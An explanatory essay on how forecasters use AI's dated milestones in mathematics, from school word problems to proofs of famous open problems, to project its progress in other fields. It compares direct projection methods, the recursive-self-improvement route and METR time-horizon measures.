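# Using AI's progress in mathematics to forecast its progress in other fields

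## What is inferred when maths is used to predict other fields

Forecasters use the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) in mathematics to estimate when it will match, and then surpass, human experts in AI research, laboratory science and office work. AI has improved faster in mathematics than in other fields, and its milestones there can be dated. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world contest for school pupils. In 2026 they began to settle famous open problems. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) lists among the recent results a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture with large consequences for the study of prime numbers.

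The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in June 2026 that whatever happens in maths "will tell us about what will happen to the rest of the world", in *Grant Sanderson*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. Drew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, called maths a proxy for almost any activity that takes a lot of intelligence, and mathematicians perhaps "the canaries in the coal mine", in The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*. Others doubt that progress in maths predicts progress elsewhere. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, pointed out that people gave the AI systems both the problems and the history of work on them, and questioned the leap from there to "solving" physics. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who has built maths benchmarks, argued in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*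 that AI could be vastly superhuman at maths for several years and still do most white-collar jobs worse than people.

### The premises

Written out, the inference has three premises:

1. AI passed levels A, B and C in maths on known dates.
2. The other field has levels that match A, B and C.
3. Whatever carried AI from A to C in maths will carry it from A to C in the other field.

Here, maths is the source field and the field being predicted is the target field. If the premises hold, a forecaster can use the dates of AI's progress in maths to derive dates for the target field. But each premise leaves the forecaster a choice, and these choices can shift the predicted dates by years.

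### Which levels, and on which dates

Most of the dates come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A typical one is GSM8K, a set of school word problems from 2021. Hilton, who helped develop it, calls it essentially obsolete by the end of 2023. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the top models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. No single test therefore covers all of AI's progress in maths, and the record moves from school problems to Olympiad problems to open problems. A solved open problem provides a date but no score.

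The choice of levels matters more than the exact dates. Patel's sequence, from four-digit sums to a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven with a million-dollar prize each), takes about three years. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord starts instead with numerical calculation, which took up about half the working lives of eminent mathematicians until machines took it over in the 20th century. His next level is symbolic manipulation, such as solving equations, which software has largely automated over the past 40 years. The level after that is proof, which AI is automating now. Ord places asking the right questions and opening new fields above proof, and sees very little evidence that AI can do either. By his sequence, the automation of maths has taken about a century and is unfinished. Both sequences are accurate, but someone using maths to estimate how long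 another field will take would get three years from Patel's and more than a hundred from Ord's.

### What counts as a matching level

Forecasters tend to match tasks across fields by how hard people find them, such as an exam with an exam or an unsolved case with an unsolved problem. But AI's ability is uneven across tasks that people find similarly hard, a property researchers call jaggedness, and it is uneven even within mathematics. Sanderson told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI has been able to solve Olympiad geometry in seconds since 2024, while it struggled with combinatorics, the more puzzle-like problems about counting and arranging. The Olympiad sets six problems from four subjects, so two subjects usually come up twice, and in 2024 combinatorics was one of them. Sanderson said AI would have won its gold that year if geometry had come up twice instead. The choice of questions may therefore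 have delayed one of the best-known dates in the record by a year.

A milestone reached on the same date can also support quite different forecasts for white-collar work, depending on how AI reached it. Before any proof of the Riemann hypothesis had appeared, Sanderson imagined three ways AI might find one. It might link two areas it already knew well, as when the physicist Freeman Dyson recognised a number theorist's formula as one he knew from the study of atomic nuclei. It might build a whole new theory. Or it might just work through an extremely long argument. Sanderson thought the first skill was quite unlike what white-collar work needs, but that the ability to build the right new theory would be so general that it would be surprising if it stayed within maths.

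The top level needs the most care, because forecasters usually call it "superhuman" and the word has at least three meanings. AI can be better than most experts, better than the best expert, or better than a whole field working on a problem for years. An Olympiad gold shows something like the first, since dozens of pupils win one every year. An OpenAI model achieved the third on one problem in May 2026, when it disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 and nobody had settled. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Even outdoing a whole field can take less than it seems to. In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, Kucharski quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on another Erdős problem that AI solved: the people who had tried it "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Outdoing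 a field once is also far from being "robustly superhuman" at research-level maths, as Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who helped organise a meeting at OpenAI on the future of the subject, meant the phrase.

How a forecast defines the top level can affect its result more than anything else. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires that someone put the machines to work, was 2116.

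### Whether the cause carries over

The third premise concerns what drives progress, which in maths is usually thought to be reinforcement learning. A model tries tasks many times, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Asterisk's *Automating Math* gives the example of AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go through trial and error, with an automatic signal to mark successful strategies. Such training works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check easily and reliably, and maths has plenty of them. Epoch AI's *AI in math* singles out maths because software can verify the answers and the hardest problems reach the frontier of human knowledge.

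Checking a proof is harder than checking a number against an answer key, but maths has a tool for it that is rare in other fields. In a formal proof, the writer sets out every step in a language with exact rules, and a program called a proof checker tests each step against those rules. Lean is the best-known such system. Formal proofs are long and pedantic, and most mathematicians still write for human readers, but a proof that passes can be trusted before anyone has understood it. Sanderson remarked that every other field would badly want this kind of check.

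Kucharski uses law as a historical example of a field without anything like a proof checker. The Prussian legal code of 1794 was meant to cover every possible situation with logical rules, and it ran to more than 17,000 articles. It left technical terms undefined, and judges still had to rely on their own interpretation in cases the code didn't answer. Writing law down formally did not give lawyers such a checker, because people disagreed about what was fair.

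How much of the maths record carries over to other fields depends on two questions that Toner raised about AI in general in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. The first is where else, beyond maths and coding, a computer can grade answers to hard problems. The second is how far gains on graded tasks spill over to other tasks, which researchers call transfer. AI could improve in a field with automatic grading much as it has in maths. Progress in other fields depends on transfer, and the maths dates alone don't show how long that will take.

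### Three direct projections

Suppose a forecaster accepts all three premises. There are still three different sums to do.

- A **same-duration projection** gives the target field as many years as maths took between two matching levels.
- A **fixed-lag projection** has the target field repeat the maths record a set number of years later.
- A **same-rate projection** starts from the target field's present level and applies the rate of improvement seen in maths.

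A common measure of AI's rate of progress is the length of task it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk from about 2025, the speaker used a doubling time of about seven months to project when AI would manage a full day's intellectual work. The speaker called the argument compelling "if you believe in straight lines on log plots".

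An invented field, tunnel auditing, shows how the calculations can give different results. Tunnel auditors check the plans of tunnels before anyone digs. Level A is a trainee's exercise, level B is the hardest question in the licensing exam, and level C is a case that the leading firms have failed to solve for years. In this example, AI reached A in August 2024 and B in October 2026. The matching dates in maths are December 2023 for school word problems, July 2025 for Olympiad gold and May 2026 for the unit distance conjecture, so AI took 29 months to get from A to C in maths.

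The same-rate projection also needs a measure of the distance between tasks, which here is how long each takes a person. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician quoted in Willison (2025), estimated that an Olympiad problem takes an average of 1.5 hours and good research takes months or years. If a school word problem takes three minutes and the open problem takes 1,000 hours, about half a working year, then task length doubled a little over 14 times in 29 months, or roughly once every two months. In tunnel auditing, the exam question takes a skilled person 8 hours and the unsolved case takes 8,000, which leaves about ten doublings to go.

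| Projection | Calculation | Level C in tunnel auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Same-duration | August 2024 plus 29 months | January 2027 |
| Fixed-lag | May 2026 plus the 15-month lag at level B | August 2027 |
| Same-rate | October 2026 plus ten doublings of two months | June 2028 |

The first two dates differ only because tunnel auditing has fallen further behind maths, from 8 months at level A to 15 months at level B. A forecaster who used the lag from level A would add 8 months to May 2026 and get January 2027, the same date as the same-duration answer. The third date is later mainly because it uses the average pace of maths over all 29 months. Maths completed its last step, which was nearly as large as the auditors', at about twice that pace. The three dates would agree only if the target field trailed maths by a constant interval and had equally spaced levels, and maths had progressed at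 a steady pace.

On these figures, progress in maths was faster between July 2025 and May 2026, when the doublings came about once a month. Using only that period would move the same-rate date from June 2028 to about September 2027. The 1,000 hours is a guess, but ten times as many hours would bring the date forward by only about four months. The choice to use the maths rate matters far more. If the trainee's exercise takes 15 minutes, AI's progress in tunnel auditing amounts to five doublings in 26 months, and at that pace AI would reach level C in February 2031.

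### The indirect route

Progress in maths can also be used to forecast progress in fields that may not resemble it, such as tunnel auditing. AI becomes very good at verifiable tasks. Much of AI research consists of such tasks, since an experiment can show whether a new training recipe works better than the old one. AI therefore speeds up AI research, and the faster research produces models that are better at everything, including work that no computer can grade.

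In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) uses this indirect route to forecast AI that equals the best human experts in every field by 2030. A forecaster can take this route while doubting the direct one. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work.

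On this route the second premise has to hold only for AI research. But the forecast also needs a new premise, that faster AI research leads to broadly more capable models, and much of the disagreement is about this premise. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering that large training runs need, and to make experiments far easier, but doesn't expect the resulting models to be "dramatically different in nature". Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway burst of AI progress. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human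 expert before 2029, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

The two routes also imply different timing. In the direct projections, AI reaches expert level in each field on a separate schedule, and should do so late in a field where it has been falling further behind its progress in maths. If the indirect route is right, AI would reach expert level in many fields at around the same time, soon after AI research speeds up, so its past progress in a field is a poor guide to when it will reach that level.

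## How AI went from school arithmetic to famous open problems

The dates that forecasters take from maths come from two kinds of event. Until the end of 2025 AI mostly worked on questions with known answers, so its scores could be compared with people's. Since early 2026 the main events have been open problems, where the only human yardstick is how long people had tried and failed. The main steps were these:

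| Date | Test or problem | What AI did | Human yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | MATH (contest problems) | About 7% | A three-time Olympiad gold medallist got 90% |
| October 2021 | GSM8K (school word problems) | 33% to 55% | A bright pupil of about 13 should get nearly all of them |
| March 2023 | GSM8K | 92% | The same |
| July 2024 | International Mathematical Olympiad | 28 points of 42, silver | One point short of gold |
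| September 2024 | AIME (US contest) | 74% | Pupils qualify through an earlier contest |
| November 2024 | FrontierMath | Under 2% | Hours or days of a specialist's time per problem |
| July 2025 | Olympiad | 35 points of 42, gold | About one contestant in ten wins gold |
| December 2025 | AIME and FrontierMath | 100% and about 40% | As above |
| February 2026 | First Proof, first round | About half of ten questions | Mathematicians had just answered them in their own research |
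| May 2026 | Unit distance conjecture | Disproof | Open since 1946 |
| July 2026 | Olympiad | Perfect scores | A handful of contestants |
| July 2026 | Jacobian conjecture | Counterexample | Open since 1939 |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem | Proof that solutions can break down | A Millennium Prize problem since 2000 |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Proof | Open since 1859 |
| December 2026 | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Disproof | Open for decades |

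### Questions with known answers

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced the MATH benchmark, a set of 12,500 problems from school maths contests, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. They also gave some of the problems to people. A computer science doctoral student who did not especially like maths got about 40%, and the best models of the time scored far lower.

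GSM8K is much easier, with problems that take a few steps of ordinary arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained the largest version of GPT-3 on worked examples, and it got about a third of the answers right. They then had the model write a hundred solutions to each problem and trained a second model to pick the best, which raised the score to about 55%. The number of attempts allowed therefore affects when AI reaches a given score, and it matters even more for the open problems.

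In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Patel said that models that year couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Both descriptions are fair, because the word problems use small numbers, and a model can be good at working out which calculation to do but still make mistakes in long ones.

The next jump was the fastest on record. Every answer on the AIME, an American contest, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can grade it instantly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, solved about 12% of that year's problems. Four months later o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, solved 74%. By December 2025 GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on the 2025 contest, so the AIME could no longer measure further improvement.

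Epoch AI built FrontierMath to last longer. Its problems are original and unpublished, and they cover most of modern mathematics. Models solved under 2% of them at the launch in November 2024. OpenAI reported about 25% for its o3 model in December 2024, and about 40% on the main set for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. When Epoch AI interviewed Daniel Litt around the end of 2025, one interviewer extrapolated the trend and expected models to saturate the benchmark by the end of the following year. At the time of the interview, Epoch was already preparing a version with problems that nobody had solved.

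The Olympiad medals understate how much changed between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems won silver by solving four of the six problems. People at the company first translated the problems into the formal language of Lean, a proof checker, and the systems took up to three days to produce some of the formal proofs. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five problems, which earned them seven more points. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit.

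Contest problems are an imperfect test of research ability because their setters know that a short solution exists. To avoid this problem, eleven mathematicians published First Proof in February 2026, a set of ten questions that had come up in their own unpublished work, and encrypted the answers for a week. The public models they had tested beforehand answered two correctly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind used stronger systems during the week, and experts who read the results judged that each had answered five or six correctly. A second round followed later in the year.

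### Open problems

When Epoch interviewed Litt, he thought the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as an easy or medium Olympiad problem. They were open mainly because hardly anyone had tried them. Many came from the long list of questions Paul Erdős left behind. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a typical system from spring 2026, in which a language model proposes proof strategies and Lean checks every step. That system solved nine of the Erdős problems.

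The unit distance conjecture, which AI disproved, was a much more important problem. Erdős had expected the largest possible number of unit-distance pairs among n points to grow only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+δ) for every fixed δ > 0. The disproof shows that for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs. The Algorithmic Bridge called the conjecture the first prominent open problem, central to a subfield, that AI had solved autonomously. Kucharski quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, "without any hesitation".

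A single counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that turn n numbers into n other numbers using only polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map gives the factor by which it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if that factor is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses the first. Litt (2026) recounts in *The End of Mathematics* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample in three or more dimensions, which Anthropic's model Fable had found. One can check such an example with almost no theory, by computing the determinant and finding two inputs with the same output.

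In August OpenAI released ten proofs in maths and computer science. On 6 October it released 377, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. By then it had also solved its first Millennium Prize problem.

### Navier–Stokes: what went in and what came out

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a breakdown in which some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine, outside forces may act on the fluid, but in the prize version they must be smooth. A rough force would prove little, because a violent enough push could make any fluid break down.

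OpenAI started on 1 September 2026, after hearing rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. According to the account Willison quotes, the company assigned all the open Millennium problems and a few others to its agents, which are copies of a model that work and exchange messages on their own. About 88 hours later, the agents had a proof that a singularity can form. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 more hours to formalise the proof and check it in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

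On Navier–Stokes alone, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person talking at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 working years to say as much. The agents were therefore closer to a large research field compressed into four days than to a single mathematician, although nearly all of that text presumably explored approaches that didn't work.

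How much the agents started with is in dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the problem for about a year with several companies' models. By mid-August they had a breakdown result for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI's proof used a method similar to theirs, and that the company denied all the allegations about the proof's origins. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that on 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

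Litt remarks that when one lab repeats another's result, the repeat adds little beyond the cost of the tokens and "perhaps a few bits of information" that existing models can solve the problem. The rumour gave OpenAI similar information before it began. The proof is still real, but the 88 hours are therefore a poor estimate of how long such a system would need on a problem with no hint that a solution was near.

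### The Riemann hypothesis: three results in four months

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which a certain infinite sum, suitably extended, equals zero. The hypothesis is that all of them, apart from some that are easy to find, lie on the vertical line in the complex plane with real part ½. If this is true, the number of primes up to x never differs from the value given by a known formula by much more than √x.

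In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, and all 650 ideas from its first session failed. But Anthropic reported in August that Claude had improved a related bound during the attempt. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this to 67.2%, using a method that could not be extended to a full proof.

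Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported the next step in October, an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis allows zeros of the zeta function off the critical line, provided they all stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where such zeros can occur. One mathematician called the implications "staggering".

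The full proof came on 20 November from Claude and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's statement at length. The statement is unusually specific about who did what. The proof builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which settles an analogous hypothesis for polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's method builds a function that vanishes many times at the same points, then counts how often it can do so. Differentiating a polynomial shows how many times it vanishes at a point, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to differentiation.

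Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and found the right full-scale setting for them. There the repeated vanishing had to come from theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested chaining about √X of them, where X is the size of the numbers under study. Alpöge expects this one line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The statement's timeline covers 41 days, from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to a proof of the more general hypothesis on 16 November.

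The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and volunteers certified it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) logs the checks on all 175,187 files. One of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in under half an hour.

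Sanderson had imagined three routes to a proof: sheer length, a link between known areas, and a new theory. Length clearly played a part in this one. Alpöge says the proof also links known areas, by carrying Stepanov's idea over into the theory of symmetric functions, and expects others to simplify the argument massively. Until they do, it will be hard to judge whether it contains a new theory.

Two weeks later OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere under continuous stretching also matches it smoothly, with no creases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that one exception is enough to refute the conjecture. Lean accepted the proof that such an exception exists, and OpenAI's six papers also show that there are infinitely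 many.

### How long the crossing took

Forecasters use the term "crossing time" for the number of years AI takes to go from beginner level to better than the best humans in a field. In maths, at least three starting points and three end points are plausible.

| Start | To unit distance (May 2026) | To Navier–Stokes (September 2026) | To Riemann (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH released, March 2021 | 5 years 2 months | 5 years 6 months | 5 years 8 months |
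| GSM8K released, October 2021 | 4 years 7 months | 4 years 11 months | 5 years 1 month |
| GPT-4 gets 92% on GSM8K, March 2023 | 3 years 2 months | 3 years 6 months | 3 years 8 months |

Estimates of how long AI took to go from school arithmetic to famous open problems range from a little over three years to a little under six, mostly depending on the chosen starting point. Moving the start from 2023 back to 2021 adds as much as two years. Moving the end from the unit distance conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis adds only six months, even though mathematicians consider the Riemann hypothesis far more important.

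A strict reading of the definition favours 2023 as the starting point, because models in 2021 did worse than a bright schoolchild on word problems and took the next two years to reach beginner level. A forecaster may still prefer 2021, because the record in many other fields also begins with a new benchmark and a score near zero. Either year is defensible if the forecaster uses the equivalent starting point in the target field. A forecaster who counts from near-zero scores in maths but from competent beginner's work in biology will predict too late a date for biology.

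The pace also changed. AI took 28 months to get from 92% on school word problems to Olympiad gold, then 14 months to get from Olympiad gold to a Millennium problem, which most people would consider a much bigger step.

The OpenAI results since May 2026 come from internal models, whereas most of the benchmark scores come from models that the public could use at the time or soon after. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used an internal model well ahead of its best public one. A forecaster who compares the date of that result with a public model's score in another field will overestimate how far behind the other field is.

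### The work above proof

All these dates are for one activity, settling statements that somebody has already written down. Ord makes a separate argument for each of the two activities that rank above proof, asking the right questions and opening new fields.

The argument about questions starts from the fact that there are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out if it worked through them all. Adding a program to judge how interesting each statement is would not help, because there would still be too many to look at. Mathematicians somehow reach the important questions while generating only a tiny fraction of the rest.

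Ord also tries to measure how much a good question contributes to a result. Suppose that writing down a theorem takes 200 bits. The matching yes-or-no question contains 199 of them, and the answer supplies the last. A good question therefore already contains much of the information, but bits are a poor measure of effort, since the last bit of the Riemann hypothesis took 167 years.

The argument about new fields is historical. Before the 17th century nobody could state a question about expected values or independent events, because probability theory didn't exist. The geometry of curved spaces wasn't developed until the 19th century, though Ord thinks someone could have explained the main idea to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand. It took two thousand years because nobody had thought of it, not because a technique was missing. Ord also thinks new fields keep maths going, because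 mathematicians prove many of a field's deep but reachable theorems within a few decades.

Ord leaves open whether AI can do these things, and he grants that it may learn to very quickly. Researchers have no good benchmark for the quality of a question, so they can't measure how well AI asks questions or reward it in training for asking good ones. AI may have picked up the skill anyway from reading mathematics or learning to prove things.

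Patel turns Ord's sentence around, replying that AI solved a Millennium problem "all without the ability to ask powerful questions" or to find new fields. If AI really lacks those skills, the ability to prove theorems achieves more on its own than almost anyone supposed, and a forecaster who waits for the missing skills before expecting large effects will wait too long.

The reply counters the view that AI would have to learn to build theories before it could solve the famous problems. It doesn't undermine Ord's main claim, because people posed every problem in the record. Erdős asked about unit distances, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose the prize problems, and OpenAI's staff gave their agents the list. Even in the Riemann proof, where Claude's contribution was most surprising, Alpöge picked the two ideas and the setting in which to combine them. A forecaster can therefore use the record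 to date when AI could solve a field's hardest stated problems, but not when it could decide what a field should work on.

Other critics hold that a proof nobody understands is worth little. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* starts from the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share and that gives them insight, a definition that excludes the 17 million lines. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

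Terence Tao makes the most practical version of the complaint in a lecture that McBurnett also quotes. He asks mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for digesting proofs, which includes explaining them, refereeing them and finding for each result "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI may speed up this work too. Human experts had unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof by the time Quanta Magazine wrote about it. For the narrower purpose of dating what AI can do, an ugly proof still counts if it passes every check, because nobody could produce one before.

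### Uneven ability within maths

Litt, who works in algebraic geometry and number theory, told Epoch AI that the models' abilities were uneven around the end of 2025. They were better than Litt at proving inequalities and useful in optimisation. In algebraic geometry, they mostly searched the literature for the statement or something close to it, then added one or two steps of reasoning. When asked to run in a loop and find an interesting new example, they failed essentially every time. Litt said a graduate student with the same knowledge could have done far more with it.

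Litt offered two explanations. Some areas have more training data, partly because experts at the AI companies work in them. And in some areas a model can write code that helps. For example, it can search numerically for a counterexample to an inequality, but for many questions about abstract geometric objects there is nothing useful to compute. Litt also warned against reading too much into the pattern, because there were only three or four strong models and each was like one more mathematician with particular strengths.

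Litt thought the biggest obstacle was duration. Models could not do any task that takes a person six months, in maths or anywhere else, and Litt expected them to do good research once they could complete software projects of that length. According to the same interview, a professional mathematician might well need longer for an Olympiad problem than the contestants get, and contest problems draw on a small, known set of techniques, while research problems have no such limit. The hours people need are therefore an unreliable way to compare the difficulty of an Olympiad problem with that of an open conjecture.

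That account of AI's strengths and weaknesses was out of date within a year. The Jacobian conjecture belongs to algebraic geometry and the Riemann hypothesis to number theory, the two subjects Litt had named as weak. In May, Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who commented on the unit distance result, had called the frontiers of knowledge "very spiky" and predicted similar successes in many other areas.

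By August Litt was writing about a different danger. Litt told a story at the OpenAI meeting, whose premise was that AI would become robustly superhuman at maths. In the story, which was explicitly not a prediction, this happens but progress still stalls. Researchers keep collecting credit for papers that nobody reads, stop discussing unfinished work because a model could complete it first, and lose touch with the subject. From 2029 in the story, models do everything mathematicians do now, including building theories and making conjectures.

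The same talk gives some evidence that the unevenness persists in another form. Three groups produced very similar proofs of Feige's conjecture, a problem in probability, almost simultaneously. An OpenAI model replicated the Jacobian counterexample, and Anthropic replicated many of OpenAI's results. Some of the autonomous results also finished off a problem after deep recent work by others, which Litt calls a "last mile" flavour. If different models keep solving the same problems, the problems within reach are a particular subset, and a long list of successes is weaker evidence about the remaining problems than it would be if the solved ones were a random sample.

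### Attempts, failures and what gets reported

The number of problems an AI solves depends on how many people tried it on and how often it succeeded, but news reports usually give only the number solved. Tao raised this early in 2026 about the Erdős problems. He estimated that an AI tool had perhaps a 1% or 2% chance of solving any given one, but people could run it on hundreds and announce the successes. At 2%, trying 600 open problems yields about 12 solutions. Someone who hears only about those 12 will think the tool far more capable than it is.

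OpenAI went from 10 proofs in August to 377 in October. Better models could explain the increase, but so could running the same models on many more problems, and we can't tell which from the totals alone. The difference matters for a forecast because a company can pay to try more problems at any time, whereas a higher success rate means that the AI has improved.

The best protection against selective reporting is a list of problems fixed in advance. First Proof was such a list, so its modest score of about half is more informative than many more impressive results. The Millennium problems are another, chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. Six of the seven were still open at the start of 2026, and AI has now solved two of those. OpenAI's September run tried all six and solved one. By OpenAI's token count, more than half of that run's effort went to problems other than Navier–Stokes.

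The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest result to explain by selection. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who concedes that it was once reasonable to ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But for decades people had named this problem in advance as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI. Anthropic also made a serious attempt at it in August and failed, three months before another attempt succeeded. Companies rarely announce failures, and this one became public because it had a good by-product. The later success is evidence that a mathematician and a model could do more together than before, but the two attempts involved different amounts of human guidance, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

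### In what sense AI is superhuman at maths

In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, on Schneier on Security, put AI's results at the level of PhD researchers and judged the models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". As a claim about proving theorems, this held for only a few weeks, until AI's results on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, which experienced academics had worked on for generations. It is harder to dismiss as a claim about a mathematician's whole job.

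Of the three common meanings of "superhuman", AI has clearly met the weakest for proof, since it can settle well-posed problems that most professional mathematicians could not. It has also met what sounds like the strongest, by repeatedly outdoing the entire field on particular problems in geometry, algebra, the theory of fluids, number theory and topology. It is still unclear whether AI has met the middle meaning, which is being better than the best mathematician. To do that, it would have to do better on any problem that person might take up, including problems without a clear statement. Nobody has published the success rates that would show this even for well-stated problems.

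In maths, AI beat the field first, on selected problems and with a volume of work that no individual could match. People had expected it to reach these levels in order, beating the average expert, then the best one, then the field. A forecaster who applies the 2026 dates to biology or office work is therefore predicting when AI will solve some of the hardest problems that people there have managed to state clearly. An AI that could replace the best person in the field may come earlier or later than that, and there is no date for it from maths because it hasn't happened there yet.

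## Turning milestones into a curve

A list of milestones gives their order and some dates, but not how much harder each one is than the last. AI took 14 months to get from Olympiad gold to a Millennium problem. To predict when it will reach the next level, a forecaster also needs to know how big that step is compared with the earlier ones. Benchmark percentages help only for a while, because benchmarks saturate.

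Forecasters first put models and tasks on a common scale. One widely used scale measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. The other, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), estimates difficulty only from the pattern of AI scores.

### Time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, developed the first scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. The formula is:

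chance of success = σ(β × log2(h / t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the horizon and β is a slope. If t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of the task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on its own tasks, so each doubling multiplies those odds by about 1.8.

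If a model has a horizon of 100 minutes, a 400-minute task is two doublings longer, so the model's chance of success is σ(−1.2), or about 23%. For an 80% chance, β × log2(100 / t) must equal 1.39, which means the task must be 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 20 minutes. Someone who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time can therefore give it only tasks that are at most about a fifth as long as its horizon.

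The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time AI spends on them, since AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

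The formula assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. That holds on METR's software tasks, but a video's length, for example, hardly affects how well models answer questions about it. METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half the models have a slope below 0.25.

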